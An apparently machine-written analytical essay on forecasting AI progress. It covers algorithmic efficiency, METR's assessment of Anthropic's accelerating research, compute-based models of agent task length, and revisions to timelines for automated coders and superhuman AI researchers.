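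Loss-based estimates also measure something different from benchmark-based ones. If a developer adds worked solutions to the training data, the model may get much better at mathematics while its loss on general web text hardly changes. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Loss-based estimates leave out these gains, while benchmark-based estimates include at least some of them, along with any gains from training models for the benchmark itself. A loss-based figure of 3-fold a year and a benchmark-based figure of 10-fold could therefore both be right.

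Even so, a 10-fold efficiency gain each year is hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms seem to have changed. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3. At that rate, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models have much in common. The essay's two explanations are better data and improvements that save more compute in larger training runs.

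### Improvements that help large runs most

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate an improvement that saves more compute in larger training runs. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

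The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a later paper in which Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of network many language models used before transformers. According to Epoch AI's account, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{15}$ FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

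This is the tilt in the line between compute and capability that forecasters have to distinguish from a shift. If the loss falls as $C^{-q_1}$ with the old method and as $C^{-q_2}$ with the new one, the factor by which the new method saves compute is

$$G(C) \propto C^{\,q_2/q_1 - 1}$$

which stays the same at every scale only if the two exponents are equal. The two measurements imply that $q_2/q_1$ is about 1.4, so the saving grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The transformer didn't just save compute. It raised the return on compute, at least as far as loss is concerned.

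Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue without new ideas. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a saving that rises this way with compute roughly doubles every year. Comparing each year's transformers with the old LSTMs would then show steady algorithmic progress of about twofold a year, even if nobody had improved the transformer since the first year.

When Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to $10^{23}$ FLOP, the total saving was more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it came from two changes, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and text. The benefit of the Chinchilla rule should grow with scale, because the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues put too much of each increase in compute into model size, which left models increasingly oversized for their training text. The other improvements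 in the analysis added very little.

The 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the experimental trends by five orders of magnitude, and the slopes could change over that range. The LSTM experiments stopped below $10^{17}$ FLOP and the others at $10^{18}$. The experiments also didn't test improvements in data or post-training. Scale-dependence can't easily explain why models improved over a year in which, according to the newsletter essay, training compute hardly grew. Better data seems a more likely explanation.

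If savings do grow with scale, past progress can't be divided cleanly between compute and algorithms, because most of the gain needed both. Effective compute treats the gain from better methods as a single number, but the transformer would have reduced the compute needed only about sixfold if training compute had stayed at $10^{15}$ FLOP, and the later growth in compute would have achieved far less with LSTMs.

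In the table at the start of this section, tenfold algorithmic progress a year would still add 8 points a year to the index if compute stopped growing. But if part of that tenfold gain comes from old inventions helping more in larger training runs, that part would stop too, and the index would rise by less than 8 points a year.

### How much a company would overstate its progress

Davidson accepts the problem but thinks it is small in the figures that AI companies use. He asks whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion, meaning ever faster improvement with roughly constant computing hardware. Many models of this depend on the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research and their effort grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If the ratio is above 1, doubling effort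 more than doubles efficiency, which then more than doubles effort, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the rounds shrink and the acceleration fades.

Since compute would hardly grow during such an explosion, efficiency growth should be measured at constant compute. Davidson suspects that companies measure it while also increasing compute. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. It estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the 2026 model, and concludes that its methods have become 3.3 times as efficient. To hold compute constant, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that model, the right figure is 2.5.

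The company has overstated the gain by a third, far less than someone would by comparing methods a decade apart. Comparing more often reduces the error further, because compute has less time to grow between comparisons. If the company compared methods every quarter, and the advantage of new methods in large runs built up evenly over the year, the overstatement would fall to about 7%.

Even a small correction could matter for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, though, because published estimates of the ratio fall both above and below 1. If research effort tripled over the year in Davidson's example, a 3.3-fold gain would give a ratio of 1.1, and a 2.5-fold gain would give 0.83. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish data that would settle the question.

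For an ordinary forecast, Davidson's correction gives the number needed to predict progress under a compute slowdown. It doesn't address a second way compute limits research. If a new method's advantage appears only in large runs, researchers who can't run large experiments may never find out that it works.

### When small models beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that compute is a poor predictor of what a model can do, because methods keep improving and small models keep overtaking larger ones.

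Some of these cases are weak evidence about compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU. But it was trained on more text, and Epoch AI's essay estimates that the two models used about the same amount of training compute.

In other cases, the newer model really did need less compute. Suppose it was trained with a tenth of the compute of a model released two years earlier, and methods improved fourfold a year in between. Its effective compute is 1.6 times that of the older model, so it should perform better. This doesn't show that compute stopped mattering, because the developer could have used the same methods in a larger run. Ruan and colleagues found that ability rises steadily with compute within a single model family.

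Hooker's argument is stronger against using compute alone to compare models from different years or developers. Training runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 and 2026 produce very different models, so a prediction that an agent will manage week-long tasks at a given number of FLOP goes out of date within a year or two. To correct for this, a forecaster must know how fast methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

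### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The companies have much better data, and in 2026 METR saw some of Anthropic's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

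The data covered most of what a forecaster would want. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi, quotes METR's list, which includes training compute in each area, algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL, headcount, staff surveys, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

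METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

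The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index also has no natural scale, and on some scales the line hardly bends in October 2025.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

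These differences are large enough to change a forecast. If an agent's time horizon had been doubling every six months and its growth rate then rose in proportion to the index, the horizon would grow 4.6-fold in a year at 1.1 times the old rate, 7-fold at 1.4 times, 14-fold at 1.9 times and 56-fold at 2.9 times, compared with fourfold at the old rate.

METR also weighed evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgment, not a confidence interval.

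### What caused the acceleration

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though compute could still have contributed to progress as it had before. This may be the assessment's most important finding for forecasting from compute. A forecaster who knew in October 2025 exactly how much training compute Anthropic would use over the next year, and applied the historical relation between compute and capability, would have predicted only about half the gain.

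METR's main explanation for the acceleration is AI help with research. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. According to Brinsa, another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

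For now, AI systems mostly assist human researchers. METR found that they couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. METR also read a private version of the August report, which gave a central estimate just below 2, and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration.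 METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two sides may disagree less than it appears from these numbers, because they use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with its past rate, while Anthropic's August statement compares it with what the rate would be without AI. If progress is twice as fast as it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as it was. AI is then speeding up progress by a factor of $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$, which is less than a doubling.

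METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of training compute, compute for experiments, data or new algorithmic ideas would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them. Even with access to all the evidence, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, saying the details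 are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR compares the past year with a baseline of the 19 months before it, and says Anthropic's progress during that baseline may have been unusually slow. If a company normally gains 13 points a year, but gains 10 a year during the baseline and 19 the year after, its progress is 1.9 times the baseline rate but only about 1.5 times its normal rate. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

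Much of the case for a lasting change also depends on models nobody outside Anthropic can test. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make that reading much less plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, with training runs that ended between July and October. But there has been less time to learn whether their scores reflect real usefulness, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement on other work.

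Staff estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's output isn't the company's rate of progress. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already criticized the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

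Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains the claim behind such surveys. If the speed-up were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up its AI systems and have every technical employee work four times as fast without them, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thinks a speed-up this large is very unlikely.

Counts of code, though seemingly more objective, can also overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if code quality stayed the same, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly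 overstates the true gain in productivity.

A sceptic can also accept that AI has sped up research but doubt that the gains will continue to accelerate it, because researchers who write code faster still have to wait for training runs. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to a power $w$, with compute for experiments held fixed. If AI has made researchers 12 times as productive but sped up progress only 1.7-fold, then $w$ is about 0.2, and doubling their productivity again would speed up progress by only 15%. If the same 1.7-fold speed-up came from a doubling of productivity, then $w$ is about 0.75, and another doubling would speed up progress by nearly 70%.

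Doubting the staff's self-reports therefore weakens the case for doubting feedback. If their estimates are right, productivity matters little for the pace of progress, which would make runaway acceleration unlikely. If the estimates are wildly inflated, a small gain in productivity came with a large speedup in progress, and further gains should have large effects too, unless hiring or a slow baseline explains the speedup.

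## Forecasting task length from future compute

Forecasting when agents will be able to complete month-long tasks requires estimating how much compute developers will have and what they'll get from it, including any better algorithms it helps them find. In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues proposed two equations for doing this.

### The model

The first equation is $H = F(AC)$, which makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. $F$ can be any smooth function. The second comes from the economics of innovation and describes how algorithms improve:

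$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is research compute, the compute developers use for experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much progress speeds up when developers run more experiments, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Write $g$ for a growth rate, with a subscript for the quantity that grows. The first equation then gives

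$$g_H = r\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $r$ is the return on compute. Dividing the second equation by $A$ gives $g_A \propto E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If research compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too. Above that rate, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows. Below it, the numerator grows faster and progress speeds up. At the steady rate both grow equally fast, so $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that progress closes half the distance to this rate within months.

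If training compute and research compute both grow at the same rate $g$, the two results combine into

$$g_H = r\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $r$ at about 0.454, and cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. The multiplier on $g$ is then $0.454 \times 1.95 \approx 0.89$. With compute growing fivefold a year, the horizon would double every 5.8 months, fairly close to METR's long-run figure.

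The forecast also needs $r$ to stay constant as compute grows, which makes $F$ a power law. Whitfill and colleagues argue that it did from 2019 to 2025, because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, and under the equation this is possible only if $r$ is constant. But a rising contribution from algorithms could have offset a falling return on compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that data up to 2025 can't guarantee that $r$ will stay constant in later years.

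### Whether research depends only on compute

The second equation has no term for research labor. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by assuming that compute, not labor, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the model can't be evidence against one.

It also has a large effect on what a slowdown in compute would do. Suppose that algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year whatever happened to compute. With $r = 0.454$ and compute growing fivefold, the horizon would double every 6.4 months, which matches the long-run trend just as well. The two assumptions give different doubling times once compute growth changes:

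| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms depend on research compute | Algorithms improve at a fixed pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 2.5-fold | 11.2 months | 8.4 months |
| None | Doublings get ever further apart | 14.6 months |

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers as a second input, with about two-thirds of the weight. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grows slowly. AI systems that do research would count as labor too, and their numbers could grow much faster. METR's conclusion that AI help caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is hard to reconcile with a model in which labor doesn't matter.

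A survey in OpenAI's November report gives a rough indication of how much compute and labor each matter. Researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If those two losses are equivalent, the two-input version of the model gives compute a weight of about 0.59 and labor 0.41. This estimate is uncertain because the survey asked about a hypothetical choice, but it suggests that compute is an important input, though not the only one.

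### A test on two families of models

The prediction that $r$ is constant is easier to check. Within a family of models that share the same algorithms, log horizon should rise linearly with log training compute. The slope should be the same for every family, even if one family has longer horizons at every level of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points and let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for those levels ($R^2 = 0.906$).

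The points flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text. The smallest model (8 billion parameters) got about 50 times as much text per parameter as the largest (405 billion), so much of its training compute did little to lower its loss. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, which raised $R^2$ to 0.949.

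These values are high, but they're weak evidence that the return is constant. Suppose the return fell steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 over four orders of magnitude of compute, roughly the range in this test. A straight line would still explain about 99% of the variation. A forecaster using that line would expect a return of 0.45 from the next increase in compute, when the actual return would be 0.3 or less.

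When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the return to change with compute, the fit improved to 0.972 and the estimated return fell as compute grew. They call their evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, partly because it comes from only two model families. Neither family includes models trained to reason through large-scale RL, so the test can't show whether the return stayed the same when developers changed their training methods.

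### How fast compute can grow

According to Epoch AI, developers have kept training compute growing fivefold a year by using more chips, running them for longer, and buying better ones. Training costs rose 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips have delivered 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives about 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold estimate for compute.

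The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If both trends continue, the share of the world's AI computing power needed for the largest training run will double every year. If the largest run used 5% this year, the largest run next year would need 10%, and a run a little over four years from now would need all of it.

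Developers can delay this for a while by training for longer or by moving compute from research to training. Longer runs get more computation out of the same chips, but if their length doubled every year, they would soon last for years, and their methods would be out of date before they finished. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses about a tenth of all research and training compute, so shifting all of it to training would give up to a tenfold increase. But in their model, taking compute from experiments slows algorithmic progress.

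Epoch AI also estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest site would then grow about 2.2-fold a year, unless another developer builds a bigger one first. However, developers can connect several sites.

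Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the trends in scale are likely to continue through 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year for four more years, the largest run's share of total compute will grow 16-fold. Unless runs get longer, that's possible only if today's share is below about 6%.

It's hard to tell how close developers are to this limit because the makers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their training compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, found no compute estimates for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude 4. Estimates are also missing for the closed models of 2026, so the fivefold trend is much less certain for recent models than for those of 2020 to 2024.

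### What a slowdown would do to the dates

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* bases its forecast on OpenAI alone, because OpenAI has the longest record of both time horizons and compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then added the company's projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation each dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Their projected compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

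On this path, agents can complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone that had been one year away would arrive one year late, and one that had been four years away would arrive four years late.

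A declining return on compute would make the delays much longer. In the version that allows for one, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

Dates also depend on the starting point, which has moved since the forecast. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000. In the last column, the growth of training compute drops to 2.5-fold a year at the start of 2027, and the growth of the horizon slows in proportion:

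| Initial doubling time | Task length | Compute keeps growing 5-fold | Growth drops to 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | One month | April 2028 | April 2029 |
| 7 months | One year | May 2030 | December 2032 |
| 4 months | One month | May 2027 | August 2027 |
| 4 months | One year | July 2028 | September 2029 |

The forecast date for agents completing one-month tasks depends more on whether task length doubles every 4 months or every 7 than on whether compute growth slows. At the 4-month rate, agents get most of the way to one-month tasks before the slowdown has much effect. None of these dates account for AI systems speeding up AI research.

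### Whether the horizon has grown in proportion to compute

If the model is right, the growth rate of the horizon divided by the growth rate of compute should be the same in every period. With compute growing fivefold a year, a doubling every 7 months gives a ratio of

$$\frac{(12/7)\ln 2}{\ln 5} \approx 0.74$$

while a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 1.4. The same calculation with METR's estimates in days gives these ratios:

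| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Since 2023 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Since 2024 | 1.44 | 1.77 |

The ratio has roughly doubled, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend the old relationship.

The ratio of horizon growth to compute growth depends on which compute is counted. In Whitfill and colleagues' data for OpenAI, combined research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, so the ratio was about 1. In the 2025 forum post, which plotted METR's horizons against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, a tenfold increase in training compute corresponded to a fivefold increase in task length, a log-log slope of 0.69. With only four GPT models, the increase in task length was 3.2-fold, a slope of 0.51.

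The post's title adds "kind of" because newer models also had better algorithms, so neither slope measures the return on compute alone. The horizon also tracked release date more closely than compute. A reader pointed out that this may be partly because the plot included mainly frontier models, so models released around the same time varied little in compute.

### Why the ratio might have risen

The change of tasks explains some of the rise but not most of it, as the ratio since 2024 is still 1.44 on METR's original tasks. Uncertainty in human completion times is much too small to explain the rest, because ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are unusually easy, but that can't explain fast growth after 2024 either.

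Errors in the compute figures would have to be very large to bring the ratio back to 0.8. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, training compute would have had to grow about 18-fold a year instead of fivefold. After two years, the largest runs would have used 13 times as much compute as the trend implies. The supply of new chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, so it's hard to see where so much extra compute would have come from.

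Compute could still explain the jump to a particular model. Claude Mythos Preview came out about two months after Opus 4.6, and its 80% horizon was about four hours, up from roughly one. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If Anthropic also used five times as much text, training it would have taken 25 times the compute, or two years' growth at the usual rate. With a return of 0.454, that would lengthen the horizon 4.3-fold, close to the observed increase.

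The match could easily be luck, because the size is guessed from the price and individual horizon estimates are noisy. METR, which saw Anthropic's figures, is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the company's acceleration. But economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Both findings could be true if spending grew fastest on things other than training runs, such as staff or experiments.

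One such input is inference compute for research agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used \$2,400 of inference a day in October, 62% more than in September. Whitfill and colleagues' compute data exclude inference, which made sense when it mostly served customers but makes less sense now that developers use it for research.

Better algorithms could account for the whole change, but only if they improved very fast. With $r = 0.454$ and compute growing fivefold a year, doubling task length every 3.6 months requires about 32-fold algorithmic progress a year, compared with about 3.4-fold for the long-run trend. Outsiders know too little about algorithmic progress to exclude such a high rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 37.

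Much of that progress may have been the arrival of RL, which Ord argues took little compute to scale up only because it started so small. Data that OpenAI published in late 2026 support this. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss of the company's pretrained models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a much larger model. If so, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 would have come almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. However, the measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI had little held-out text to test on, and during the period it changed how its models divide text into tokens. Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact.

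If the data are right, they also weaken the case that progress will slow once RL gets expensive. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a large drop in loss by GPT-6.2, so OpenAI may have a second source of gains at about the time the gains from RL shrink.

The RL and algorithmic explanations overlap, since RL is itself a new method, but they lead to different forecasts. If the faster growth came from scaling up RL from almost nothing, the ratio should fall back towards 0.8 once RL compute grows no faster than everything else. If it came from methods that keep improving, perhaps with AI help, the ratio should stay high, and even rise if a chip shortage slows compute growth.

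### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who expected rapid gains from RL in 2025 were somewhat too early. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. METR later estimated a horizon of 3.6 hours for GPT-5, which was released that month. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Models reached eight hours about half a year later, between Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February.

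By then the long-run trend had become the worse guide. Extending the 2019–2025 trend from Opus 4.5's task length of five hours gives about 20 hours at the end of 2026, or about two doublings. Within three months, Opus 4.6 was more than halfway there, measured in doublings.

An early-2026 prediction that growth in task length would slow that year hasn't come true so far. OpenAI's agents doubled their 50% horizon on internal tasks about every five months between March and October, and the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the same pace. The prediction also had growth returning to a doubling every seven months in 2027, which can't be checked yet.

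The best-known forecast of longer tasks is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, it predicted that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's capability index that the best available models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is at most about a quarter of a working month.

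Yet the same scenario now seems to have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings at Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold speedup, which the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. The measured speedup was larger than expected even though the measured task lengths were shorter. Either agents can speed up research substantially without completing months-long tasks, or one of the two measurements is badly wrong.

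### The newest forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in 2026, which shows how much they depend on a few uncertain inputs. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for an "automated coder" from three years to one. An automated coder is a system good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

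The second change was not based on a new measurement of the trend. If the time horizon doubles every four months, requiring a horizon of one year instead of three brings the date forward by about six months ($\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ doublings). Nobody knows the right requirement. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called this uncertainty a huge weakness of forecasting from time horizons and doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also noted strong disagreement about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, which can lead to vastly different dates.

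They therefore started using two other measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading developers. They prefer the second and extrapolate the extra speed, so an engineer who works at 1.5 times the normal pace counts as 0.5 and one at twice the pace counts as 1. This measure avoids having to define a three-year task, but the data come largely from people's estimates of their own productivity.

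The model's forecast proved badly wrong within three months. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters on the November update now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was the start of 2029.

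The update uses several methods, most of which extend recent trends in Anthropic's progress or its use of AI:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Continued growth in AI's research judgment at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
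| Growth in staff's own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they're far from independent because they rely on data from the same company over much the same year. The earliest date also comes from a model whose forecast had just failed. That date is based only on the runs that matched what happened, an outcome the model had given a probability of under 4%. The model may be wrong, and keeping only the matching runs doesn't fix its other assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the model to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, its predictions moved later.

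They describe METR's heavily redacted report as their biggest reason for the change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". It reports that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also sees an urgent need for more and better concrete evidence.

*Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter response to the update, takes the acceleration seriously but doesn't accept the new dates. It puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. It also argues that much of the update was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.
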